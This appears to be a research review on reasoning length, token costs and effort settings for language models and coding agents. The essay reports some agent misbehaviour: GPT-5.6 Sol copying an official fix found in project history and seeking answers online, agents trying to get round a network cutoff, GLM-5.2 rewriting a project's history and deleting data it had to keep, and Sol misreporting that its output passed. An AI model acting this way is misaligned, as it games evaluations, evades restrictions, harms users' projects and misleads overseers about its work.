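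A version trained with an 8,000-token limit lost far less on other tasks. On GPQA Diamond, its average response fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 and its score fell by 2.2 points. In programming, its average response fell from 38,320 tokens to 8,310 and its score fell by one point. Training changes more than length, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the tokens either. They suggest that long reasoning helped much more on competition mathematics than on GPQA Diamond or programming.

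### Asking for less, and editing the text

A researcher can avoid interrupting the model by asking for more or less reasoning before it starts, but the model may then change its method as well as the length of its reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their model couldn't keep to a limit stated in tokens. When they stated the limit in steps, it wrote a few long steps or many short ones, and the total number of tokens hardly changed. The brief prompts in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* allowed fewer than 50 words for a mathematics problem, which may force a model to use a quicker method.

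Comparisons between effort settings raise the same difficulty. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on stories in which the reader has to work out what each character believes. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, OpenAI's o3 did substantially worse at higher effort. In another comparison, the effort setting made almost no difference. A model at high effort may try another approach, list more cases or check more often, and any of these could change the score. Comparing settings measures the combined effect of these changes, which is what a user choosing a setting wants to know, but it doesn't show whether the same solution would have been better or worse with fewer tokens.

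The opposite approach keeps the solution and edits its text. Besides comparing natural attempts, Wang and Reid had models rewrite their reasoning in concise and wordy versions with the same calculations, hid the numbers, and asked a model to finish the solution from each version. Models usually scored 1 to 4 points higher with the wordy version. In a related test, padding a concise version to the same length with irrelevant text gave little or no benefit. Models may respond differently to supplied text than to their own, but the padding result makes it hard to argue that token count alone explains the gain.

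Feng and colleagues found that the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors better than length did, so they took attempts that had ended in a wrong answer, removed an abandoned line, and had the model continue from there. DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 9.7% of the time when its last failed line was left in, 23.8% when the line was removed, and 22.6% when a short summary replaced it. Removing the line raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 16.5% to 27.3%.

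This is the best evidence for the critics, because it shows that a model's earlier text can mislead it even after it has backed away from a mistake. But all these attempts had failed, and abandoned reasoning is most likely to have done harm in failed attempts. In a successful attempt, the same kind of detour might have helped by ruling out a bad method. The edit also removes a particular kind of text, so it is better evidence that bad text causes errors than that length does.

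Choosing cases by their outcome can invalidate an experiment. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) raised the step limit for programming attempts that had failed and lowered it for attempts that had succeeded. If a model solves a task half the time by chance, half of its failures will succeed when rerun and half of its successes will fail, even if the step limit stays the same. Both changes would look like benefits of length. A fair test would also rerun each group at its original limit.

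### Which models do better with long reasoning

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the model. They split problems from AIME and GPQA Diamond into easy and hard halves by average accuracy across models, and split each model's attempts into short and long at that model's median length. The table gives the accuracy of each group.

| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
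|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| DAPO-32B | 80% | 54% | 5% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| R1-32B | 92% | 62% | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 90% | 52% | 51% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 47% | 22% | 12% | 6% |

On easy problems, all eight models did better with short attempts. The paper classes gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-32B and R1-32B as "long-horizon" models, which benefit from longer reasoning on hard problems, and the first three models in the table as "short-horizon" models, which don't. The last two models in the table have no special reasoning training and did worse with long attempts on both easy and hard problems.

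The classes are less distinct than their names suggest. R1-32B and QwQ-32B are in different classes, yet R1-32B gained one point from long attempts on hard problems and QwQ-32B gained nothing. Only Qwen3-32B shows a large gain. The paper attributes the difference to training, and short horizons to GRPO, the method with the length flaw. But R1-32B was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which is in the other class. DAPO, a method meant to reduce GRPO's flaw, also produced a model with much the same pattern as R1.

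To control for difficulty, Agarwal and colleagues kept only problems with both short and long attempts, but they then pooled the attempts across problems. A problem with seven short attempts and one long one counts mostly toward the short group, while a harder problem with the reverse split counts mostly toward the long group. Some confounding therefore remains, and it makes long attempts look worse than they are. Qwen3-32B's 23-point gain is more striking because it appeared despite this bias. Token limits also varied, from 5,000 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct to 32,000 for several models on AIME, so "long" meant different things for different models.

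### What would settle the question

The pooled figures provide almost no evidence about whether extra tokens do harm. Among attempts at the same problem, unusually long ones often fail, which is useful when choosing among finished answers but doesn't justify stopping a long attempt early. In experiments that change length directly, cutting a model far below its usual length lowers its score on hard mathematics by many points, while pushing small models far beyond their usual length does nothing or makes them worse. Near a model's usual length, the measured effects are mostly a few points in either direction, too small to distinguish from chance or side effects of the method in these experiments.

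A better experiment would randomly assign a target length, say 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, before each attempt. A model trained to follow such targets would attempt the same problems many times at each length, and every attempt would have to end with an answer. Researchers would group attempts by assigned length, even where the model missed its target, because a problem's difficulty can still affect the actual length. They would measure difficulty on a separate set of attempts. Training the model to follow targets might itself favor some lengths, so they would repeat the test with a second way of controlling length.

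Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 comes closest to testing this, and its accuracy rose with the assigned length. But L1 is a small model, and its targets of up to 4,000 tokens are well below the lengths at which critics report most of the harm.

The number of repeats matters as much as the design. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

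n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

attempts at each length, where p is the average accuracy. The 6.7-point gain in s1 would take about 900, or 30 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems, where Muennighoff and colleagues made one. A 3-point difference at 60% accuracy would take about 4,300, or more than 140 per problem. Repeats only establish the effect on those 30 problems, so a claim about mathematics in general would need more problems as well.

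## Where an agent's tokens go and how many can be removed

In most of the experiments so far, a model gave a single answer, and the cost depended mainly on how much it wrote. An agent may write only a few hundred tokens at each step, but it rereads its whole context every time. If it opens a file at step 3 of a 30-step run, the file stays in the context, and the user pays for the model to read it 27 times.

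### Why input grows faster than the number of steps

Suppose that an agent's starting prompt has s tokens and that each step adds a tokens, counting both what the model writes and what its tools return. At step k the model reads s + (k − 1)a tokens. Over n steps it therefore reads

total input = ns + an(n − 1)/2.

An agent whose prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step reads 360,000 tokens in total over 15 steps and 1,170,000 over 30. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the input by 3.25, and the factor approaches 4 for very long runs.

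The formula fits real runs well. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected runs of an agent trying to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in public Python projects. The average run had 40 steps, a starting prompt of 4,400 tokens and about 1,100 new tokens per step. The formula gives 1.03 million input tokens for such a run, and the researchers counted 1.0 million. The context held only 48,400 tokens at the end, so the model read each token about 20 times on average.

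This growth is quadratic, though some papers call it exponential, including *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Exponential growth would raise the total by the same percentage at each step, but in the example the 16th step adds 11% and the 31st only 6%. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the quadratic rule and points out that the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the harness holds the context to a fixed size.

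### What the discount for repeated text changes

Providers can cache the results of processing a text and charge less when the same text is sent again. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million ordinary input tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists its prices as $10 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million tokens read from it. The table applies these prices to the example and excludes output costs.

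| Steps | Total tokens read | New tokens | Input cost without cache | Input cost with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 360,000 | 38,000 | $2.88 | $0.44 |
| 30 | 1,170,000 | 68,000 | $9.36 | $0.90 |
| 60 | 4,140,000 | 128,000 | $33.12 | $2.08 |
| 120 | 15,480,000 | 248,000 | $123.84 | $5.53 |

With the cache, going from 15 to 30 steps only doubles the cost, because most of the cost is for new text. Rereading costs more than new text only after about 97 steps. At the prices of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, where cached text costs a tenth of the input price, this happens after about 23 steps.

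Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, simulated a near-perfect cache for 600 published runs of coding agents and found that 98.6% of the input would come from the cache. Ignoring the discount on cached input would overstate the cost about sevenfold, or fourfold if the cache worked only 90% as well. Cost rose with the number of steps to the power 1.23, so twice as many steps cost about 2.3 times as much. The number of steps explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, and the average size of the tool results explained 4%. The 84% is partly a result of how cost is calculated, since it is a sum over steps. But the most expensive runs also had the smallest tool results, so large files and logs can't explain their high cost.

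Token prices also determine whether an agent's input or output costs more in total. Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest expense in every phase of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 run, although an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached input token. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) found that output made up 2.7% of Kimi K3's tokens but 51% of the cost. On Fable 5.2, an output token costs 200 times as much as a cached input token, so its users probably save more from shorter output than Bai and colleagues' figures suggest.

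The discount applies only up to the first point where the prompt differs from the cached version. If a harness puts the current time at the top of the prompt, the model has to process everything below it again at each step. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, put a unique code at the top of a research agent's prompt to prevent it from using the cache. Sessions without the code cost 41% to 80% less, depending on the model. By default, Anthropic's cache also expires after five minutes without use, so a slow test can make the next step much more expensive.

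### How much runs of the same task differ

Bai and colleagues ran eight models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, four times each, with the open-source harness OpenHands. The largest gap between two runs of the same task was about 30-fold, but on average the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In Smékal's data, the cost of repeated Kimi K3 runs varied by a factor of about 1.34 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, the most expensive of four such runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold gap that Bai and colleagues found.

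Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost to see whether spending more improved accuracy. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and peaked at an intermediate cost. In the expensive runs, the agent viewed and edited the same files far more often.

An agent that is already stuck goes back to the same files, so the rereading may be a symptom of failure, just as greater length may be among answers to the same question. Higher token use doesn't indicate a better repair, but a user who stopped the high-token runs early would lose the ones that would have succeeded.

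The differences between models were larger and more consistent. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The ranking of the models stayed much the same on the 230 tasks that all eight solved, so the less efficient models weren't using more tokens only because they kept working on problems that others gave up on. On these tasks, around half of the file views and edits by models such as Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were repeat views or edits of the same file.

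On the 100 tasks that no model solved, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used under 500,000 more tokens than on the solved ones, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. Kimi K2 had the highest token use and the lowest accuracy of the eight models. All these models now have successors, but the comparison shows that an agent can use far fewer tokens on the same work without performing worse.

### Trimming what the agent rereads

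A harness can reduce input by removing old text from the context. Xiao, Gao and colleagues read 100 runs and found text that could be removed in almost all of them. Some was useless, such as long lists of passed tests. Some was redundant, such as code that appeared in a file, in the edit command and in the tool's reply. The rest had expired, such as files the agent opened while looking for the fault and no longer needed.

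AgentDiet is a tool that uses a second model to shorten the record of an agent's work while the agent is running. In one case it reduced a test report from 1,995 tokens to 259 and kept the only failing test. AgentDiet cut input tokens by 40% to 60% while the agent solved about as many tasks, but total cost fell by only 21% to 36%, because the removed text was mostly cheap cached text and the second model also costs money. Editing old text also adds cost, because the provider has to process everything after the edit again.

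Trimming saves less money now that cached text is cheaper. If trimming the test report forced the provider to write 2,000 later tokens to the cache again, the shorter report would recover that expense after about 13 further steps at Claude Sonnet 4's prices. At Fable 5.2's prices it would take about 56 steps, even if the model that does the trimming cost nothing.

Deleting tool results outright can work almost as well as using the second model. Kumar and Pandey point to a comparison that Xiao, Gao and colleagues made while choosing that model. Deletion lowered the cost to 65.5% of the original with 58% of tasks solved, and the best model they tried lowered it to 65.2% with 60% solved, so using a model improved success slightly at most and saved almost nothing more.

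Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use no second model in *TraceLite*. They found that 41.75% of tool results overlapped with another result in the same run, though the median overlap between two results was 6% of their lines. Their software deletes the repeated lines, turns older results into compact images, and clears earlier results once the agent edits the code. It cut input by 33% and cost by 21%, and the agent solved more tasks with it than with any other trimming method tested.

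In a separate experiment on 100 tasks, Xiao, Liu and colleagues gave the agent the location of the relevant code and left out the search that had found it. The agent solved 78 tasks, compared with 77 when it did the search itself, and read 30% fewer tokens. So an agent can drop a search from its context once it has the result. The experiment doesn't show that an agent can skip the search, because an earlier run had already done it.

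### Four kinds of waste in what the agent writes

In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) study what an agent writes, including its reasoning, replies and tool calls. They count text as waste if deleting it would remove no useful work, and they distinguish four kinds of waste.

| Kind | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | Repeats something already in the context | Copies a rule out of its instructions |
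| Duplicate fetch | Asks a tool for information it already has | Rereads a file that nobody has changed |
| Padding | Writes words that don't advance the task | Announces an action just before taking it |
| Detour | Takes a step that proves unnecessary | Tries an approach and abandons it |

Restating, duplicate fetches and padding make up what they call strict waste. They treat detours separately because exploring can be reasonable at the time.

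A language model judge reads the complete run, including user messages and tool results, but isn't told whether the agent succeeded. It copies out, word for word, every passage that could be removed, labels each one, and lists the later steps that depend on the text that stays. Software then finds the copied passages in the original, deletes them and counts the remaining tokens.

Under the judge's instructions, copying an airline's rule that basic economy tickets are not refundable counts as restating, but applying the rule to a particular customer's ticket counts as useful work. Rerunning a test after an edit is also useful, because the old result no longer holds. When an agent summarizes known facts to reach a new conclusion, the judge marks the summary for removal and keeps the conclusion.

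Across six models and four sets of tasks, the judge classed roughly 18% of output tokens as waste. Detours were the largest kind of waste for almost every model. The share of waste varied more between sets of tasks than between models and was generally highest on MCP-Atlas, where agents must use many unfamiliar tools. Longer runs didn't consistently waste a larger share. On more than 45% of the tasks, one agent wasted more output tokens than another needed to solve the same task.

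### Testing the judge by deleting text

Zeng, Lu and colleagues checked the judge's markings by deleting the marked text from runs of Kimi K3, a model whose reasoning is fully visible. In the main test, a judge read the reasoning at every step while the agent worked and marked only restating and padding, which it can recognize without knowing what comes next. Software deleted the marked text, and Kimi K3 then wrote its reply or tool call from what was left.

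| Text deleted | SWE-bench Verified: reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified: tasks solved | MCP-Atlas: reasoning deleted | MCP-Atlas: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Restating and padding | 41% | 89.5% | 46% | 62.3% |
| All reasoning | 100% | 73.0% | 100% | 56.0% |

Deleting all the reasoning lowered Kimi K3's score by 16 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9 on MCP-Atlas, so the model clearly uses its reasoning. Deleting only what the judge had marked made almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified and lowered the MCP-Atlas score by 2.7 points. There was no comparison with deleting a random 41% of the reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from the judge's skill at choosing what to delete and how much from Kimi K3's ability to work with missing reasoning.

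A second test deleted all strict waste up to a certain point and let the agent continue. On SWE-bench Verified, this never changed the overall success rate. On MCP-Atlas, deleting it after the first step, typically just 111 tokens, lowered success from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way, which would happen by chance only about once in 250 trials. Deletions after the second or third step did no harm. An agent's opening restatement of its task therefore seems to help when the tools are unfamiliar, even though it contains nothing new.

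The third test compared the agent's next actions with and without the marked reasoning, using 16 samples of each. On SWE-bench Verified, the actions changed significantly at 3.0% of steps, below the 5% expected by chance at the usual significance threshold. On MCP-Atlas, they changed at 10.5% of steps. Deleting all earlier reasoning changed the actions at 25.0% of steps on SWE-bench Verified and 37.9% on MCP-Atlas.

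### What a judge can know afterwards

In all of these tests, Kimi K3 wrote the text before the software deleted it. For example, the model might summarize three tool results and then draw the right conclusion. If the judge deletes the summary but keeps the conclusion, the run continues as before. But the model may have needed to write the summary to reach the conclusion, as the theory of serial computation would predict. So the tests show that an agent can do without the marked text later on, but not that a model trained never to write it would reason as well.

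Deleting text afterwards also saves little money, because the user has already paid for the output. At Fable 5.2's prices, 800 tokens of padding cost 3.2 cents to write and less than half a cent to reread at 30 later steps. A model that didn't write the padding would save more, and Zeng, Lu and colleagues suggest using the judge's markings to train such models.

Detours are harder to remove. An agent looking for a fault may open four plausible files and find it in the last. A judge can see afterwards that the other three were unnecessary, but the agent couldn't have known which file to open first. *LAMB* (2026) avoids this problem by judging each action only on the information available before the agent took it, so exploring an unchecked place doesn't count as redundant just because a shorter path existed. Detours make up the largest part of the 18%, but the claim that they can be removed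 has the least support, because neither of the tests that measured success deleted any.

The judge can also miss waste. When Zeng, Lu and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access, the agents kept trying to install software and find other ways to reach the network. They wrote much more, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge rated each attempt as reasonable on its own. The 18% also leaves out some of what the models wrote, because Claude models' reasoning is hidden and only a summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's is available. It is a rough measure of visible waste, and users may be able to save more or less than that.

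The judge also uses tokens, but Zeng, Lu and colleagues don't report how many. It would read about 70,000 tokens to audit the finished 30-step run from the earlier example, or 6% of what the agent read. A judge that read the whole context at every step would read over a million. Xiao, Gao and colleagues warn that this would double token use, and that the judge can't share the agent's cache. They kept the cost down by using a model 12 times cheaper than the agent's and showing it only a few recent steps.

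### Extra effort that is neither waste nor help

Zeng, Lu and colleagues ran Kimi K3 on the same tasks at four levels of reasoning effort: none, low, high and max. With no reasoning, it wrote much longer replies and tool calls, so it used 1.48 million more output tokens in total than at low effort, and it did slightly worse. Going from low to high effort used 0.99 million more tokens and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to max used another 0.80 million and brought no measurable gain.

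The judge considered most of the extra reasoning at max effort useful. Kimi K3 wrote 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens at max as at low, and 66% of them were useful by the judge's standard. On tasks that it solved at both high and max, max cost 1.62 times as much, but the share of waste rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. The agent took a longer route to the same result, with each part contributing to the next. Choosing high effort would therefore avoid the extra cost, while deleting restated or padded text would not. These results cover one model on four sets of tasks, and other models may stop improving at a different effort level.

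On customer-service tasks, the agent used the extra tokens to reason longer between steps, and the number of steps barely changed with effort. On SWE-bench Verified, it took more steps, which also meant more input to reread.

### Waste that comes from the harness

A harness can make a model waste tokens. Zeng, Lu and colleagues ran Kimi K3 at the same effort in five harnesses and found that it wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one as in another on the same tasks. Three of the harnesses (OpenCode, Kimi Code CLI and OpenClaw) started SWE-bench Verified tasks in the wrong Python environment, so programs couldn't find the packages they needed and the agent kept retrying. Kimi Code CLI also offered the model a timeout value that its own software rejected, so the model had to repeat the call.

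A programmer can correct such faults without changing the model, and the agent loses nothing useful. The Python fault may be less common outside the benchmark, though, because it depends on how the harness connects to the benchmark's software. The network test suggests another improvement, a harness that detects a missing connection and reports it to the model or ends a run that can no longer succeed.

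Other waste stayed the same when the harness changed. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K3 often tried to reproduce the project's original fix from memory and later abandoned the attempt. It did this at nearly the same rate in every harness but almost never on MCP-Atlas, so the behavior probably comes from the model and the type of task. Harnesses that offered more tools weren't consistently more wasteful either.

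### Clearer task descriptions

Kumar and Pandey's analysis leaves open whether an agent can take fewer steps without solving fewer tasks. Smékal shows that telling the agent more at the start can achieve this. He ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five SWE-bench Verified tasks, varying the task description and the effort level, with 15 repeats of each combination. The fullest description covered the user's need, examples of correct behavior, special cases and formal requirements. The shortest had only a title and a brief account of the user's need.

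The short description raised cost by 29.7% and the number of steps by 16.4%, although it saved about 450 to 800 prompt tokens. The cost estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval of 5% to 59%. Much of the increase came from one task, where cost rose by 115%, while the other four rose by 13% to 24%. The share of tasks solved didn't measurably change. However, Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks almost every time, so the experiment provides little evidence about hard tasks, where a missing detail might determine whether the agent succeeds.

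Removing the examples of correct behavior was the only single cut to the task description that clearly increased the number of steps. Without them, the agent took 20% more steps at low effort but only 2% more at max, where it apparently works out the missing details anyway. An average run cost $0.56 at max and $0.12 at low, so a careful description is most useful to someone who wants to save money by using low effort. The description doesn't have to be tidy. On four of the five tasks, the cheapest runs at low effort came from giving the agent the raw output of the failing tests, which shows exactly what has to work.

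## Whether higher reasoning effort makes agents more successful

An agent can spend extra reasoning tokens predicting what a command will do, or it can run the command and read the result. So findings about single answers may not carry over to agents. The first large tests, in 2025, suggested that more reasoning often did not help agents.

### Two warnings from 2025

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied about 4,000 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should act and observe the result. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the run had succeeded. Runs scored high when the agent made long plans but never carried them out, took several dependent actions without waiting for the results, or stopped without testing anything.

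Models with higher average scores solved fewer tasks. Among reasoning models, each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But this compares different models, and the smaller ones tended to have higher scores. A small model would probably solve fewer tasks regardless of how it divided its time between thinking and acting.

When Cuadron and colleagues varied only the reasoning effort, however, the model solved more tasks at higher effort. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the tasks at high effort, for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for $400. Its average overthinking score was slightly lower at high effort (2.43 against 2.77). The paper's text reports this difference as 35%, but the averages give 14%.

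o1 could achieve the same success for less money. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the run with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3% of the tasks for $800, excluding the cost of the judge. Changing the harness so that o1 at high effort could use its built-in tool-calling format helped even more. It then solved 47.7% of the tasks, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Some of the apparent overthinking may therefore have been trouble with the tools. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole gain, since the same change raised o1's score on another benchmark only from 36% to 41%.

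In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They compared lower and higher reasoning effort for 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them.

The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs". That is correct only if accuracy fell in at least 19 of the 36 comparisons, which means that no more than two of the 21 were ties. More ties than that seem likely, because the software benchmark had 50 tasks, so its scores moved in steps of 2 points, and no agent solved as many as 10% of the tasks on a scientific programming benchmark. Higher effort did better in the other 15 comparisons, so six ties would leave 15 falls and 15 gains, the even split we would expect if effort made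 no difference.

The extra effort was also small by current standards. Of the 36 comparisons Kapoor and colleagues list, 24 compared a Claude model without reasoning to the same model at "high", which meant 4,096 reasoning tokens in their software. The other 12 compared o4-mini at low and high effort. High costs limited most of the tests to a single run. So a little reasoning didn't reliably help the agents of 2025, but these results give almost no evidence about settings that allow tens of thousands of tokens.

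### Eight models at several effort levels

Sun, Kwon and colleagues published a wider comparison, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, in October 2026. They tested eight models from mid-2026 on two sets of exam questions and two agent benchmarks, changing the effort level while keeping the harness fixed. Each agent ran once per task at each level, on all 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. They left out the max setting for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because it cost too much.

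SWE-Bench Pro leaked solutions because its files included each project's later history, where an agent could find the fix that the project's programmers had written. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, the highest level tested for it. On one task, Sol without reasoning repaired the fault in 15 calls for $0.19. At xhigh, it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official fix, copied it over its own, and checked that the two files matched exactly. That run took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

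Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the history removed and internet access limited to sites that supply software packages. Sol still tried to look up answers online, on 9.1% of the tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restriction stopped these attempts. The table gives the share of tasks solved at the lowest effort level with reasoning and at the highest level tested.

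| Model and levels | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, original | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low and xhigh | 49.4%, 70.8% | 38.6%, 84.1% | 47.7%, 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low and xhigh | 65.2%, 74.2% | 56.8%, 72.7% | 50.0%, 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low and xhigh | 76.4%, 82.0% | 61.4%, 77.3% | 59.1%, 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low and xhigh | 57.3%, 75.3% | 54.5%, 79.5% | 56.8%, 50.0% |
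| GLM-5.2, high and max | 71.9%, 71.9% | 65.9%, 70.5% | 54.5%, 43.2% |
| Inkling, low and max | 31.5%, 37.1% | 18.2%, 65.9% | 25.0%, 54.5% |
| Kimi K3, low and max | 77.5%, 73.0% | 65.9%, 93.2% | 54.5%, 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low and max | 56.2%, 69.7% | 59.1%, 84.1% | 54.5%, 72.7% |

Higher effort raised the average score by 26 points on the original SWE-Bench Pro but by only 8 on the corrected version, close to the 9-point gain on Terminal-Bench. The correction lowered scores by about 2 points at the lowest effort level and 20 at the highest. Some of the 20-point drop may come from agents losing access to ordinary web pages, such as documentation, but most of the original gain probably came from agents looking up answers.

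The score changes for individual models are much less certain. With one run on each of 44 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so the drops for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 could easily be due to chance. An agent that thinks longer at every step is also more likely to hit a benchmark's cost or time limit. SWE-Bench Pro counts a run that costs more than $5 as a failure even if the repair works, and Terminal-Bench stops an agent when its time runs out.

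### Tasks that higher effort lost

Sun and colleagues put more emphasis on the tasks that agents solve at lower effort but fail at higher effort. Going from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest. The paper concludes that a higher total can hide the fact that an agent now fails tasks it could already do.

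But an agent will also fail some tasks it solved before if a user reruns it at the same effort level. Suppose Sol always gets the same result on 63 of the 89 tasks and solves each of the other 26 half the time. Two runs at the same effort would then differ on about 13 tasks, the same number that changed between high and xhigh. If each of those 13 was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

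An agent can fail tasks at high effort that it solved at low effort, even when more effort improves its chances on every task. Suppose it has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks at low effort and a 70% chance at high effort. If it tries each task once at each level, it will on average solve 28 tasks only at high effort (40% × 70%) and 18 only at low effort (60% × 30%), a net gain of 10 from high effort.

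Sun and colleagues studied this using DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks. Its makers had published four runs per task at each effort level for five of the eight models. Sun and colleagues counted a task as lost only if an agent solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four times at the higher one. Even so, all five models lost at least one task at every step up in effort. From high to xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7, and Sol lost 3 and gained 2.

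In a footnote, the paper says these losses occurred "at rates comparable to chance", so it doesn't call them systematic decreases. It shows no calculation, but the figures are consistent with chance. An agent that solves a task a quarter of the time has a 68% chance of at least one success in four runs and a 32% chance of none, so it will lose that task 22% of the time (68% × 32%) even if effort has no effect. If 19 tasks change at random, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 occurs about 36% of the time.

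The footnote deserves more weight than the abstract gives it. A user who gets one run may well see an agent fail at xhigh effort on a task it completed at low effort. Choosing low effort wouldn't prevent this, because another run at low effort would also fail on some of the tasks completed earlier. The evidence shows that agents are inconsistent from run to run, not that extra reasoning makes them worse at particular tasks.

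### What the extra effort costs

The results on cost are firmer. Sun and colleagues looked at the tasks that each model solved at every effort level, so higher effort brought no additional successes. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost of these tasks by 2.5 for Sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. The increases were larger in the four-run DeepSWE data, ranging from 4.2 times for Sol to 5.2 times for Claude Sonnet 5.

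On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost on such tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24. It made 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7 and reread a longer history each time, which raised the input cost from $0.17 to $0.60. The rest of the cost was output, which rose from about 0.7 cents to 2.3 cents per call. If the user sits idle while the model writes, and their time is worth the average American wage, the $1.24 becomes $4.62.

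These tasks were identified as easy only afterwards. A user who picks xhigh doesn't know in advance which tasks low effort would have solved, so part of the extra cost comes from that uncertainty. But the extra cost also shows that the models don't cut back much on their own when a task turns out to be simple, although developers train effort settings to allow it.

Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. On tasks that it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much with no reasoning. There was no charge for reasoning tokens, but the input charge rose from $0.0021 at low effort to $0.0258 because the model kept rereading its history. Zeng, Lu and colleagues found that Kimi K3 also wrote more with reasoning off than at low effort.

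The effect of reasoning effort on success varied by model. Luna solved 39.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks without reasoning and 49.4% at low effort. But Inkling solved 42.7% without reasoning, 31.5% at low effort and 37.1% at max, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 65.2% without reasoning and 56.2% at low effort. These are single runs, and the gaps are within the margins of error. Agents may do well without reasoning tokens because they can still work things out in their visible replies and get new information from every extra call. Turning reasoning off may therefore change how an agent works as well as reduce its reasoning effort.

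### More checking

Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps agents took in a sample of runs, covering 30 tasks from each agent benchmark. As effort rose, checking increased most. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort levels, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more in both groups of tasks.

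The paper infers that the additional checks need not change the result. That is true, but these two groups leave out every task whose result did change, which are the tasks where a check could have made the difference. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents which tested their own results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This correlation does not show that testing caused the success, because an agent that is doing well has more to test.

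Two of Sun and colleagues' cases show how checking can fail. In a DNA insertion task, Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's own test rejected it. Sol's low-effort run passed. In a software project cleanup task, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at max effort than at the lower level, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted an entry it was supposed to keep. An agent checks its work against its own understanding of the task, so if it has misunderstood a requirement, more checks based on that misunderstanding won't reveal the mistake.

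### Where higher effort clearly helped

The DeepSWE runs also provide the best evidence in favor of high effort. Sun and colleagues used them to estimate how often an agent would succeed if it could try again at the same effort level after a failed first run. The costs are averages per task and include any second run.

| Model | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
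| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
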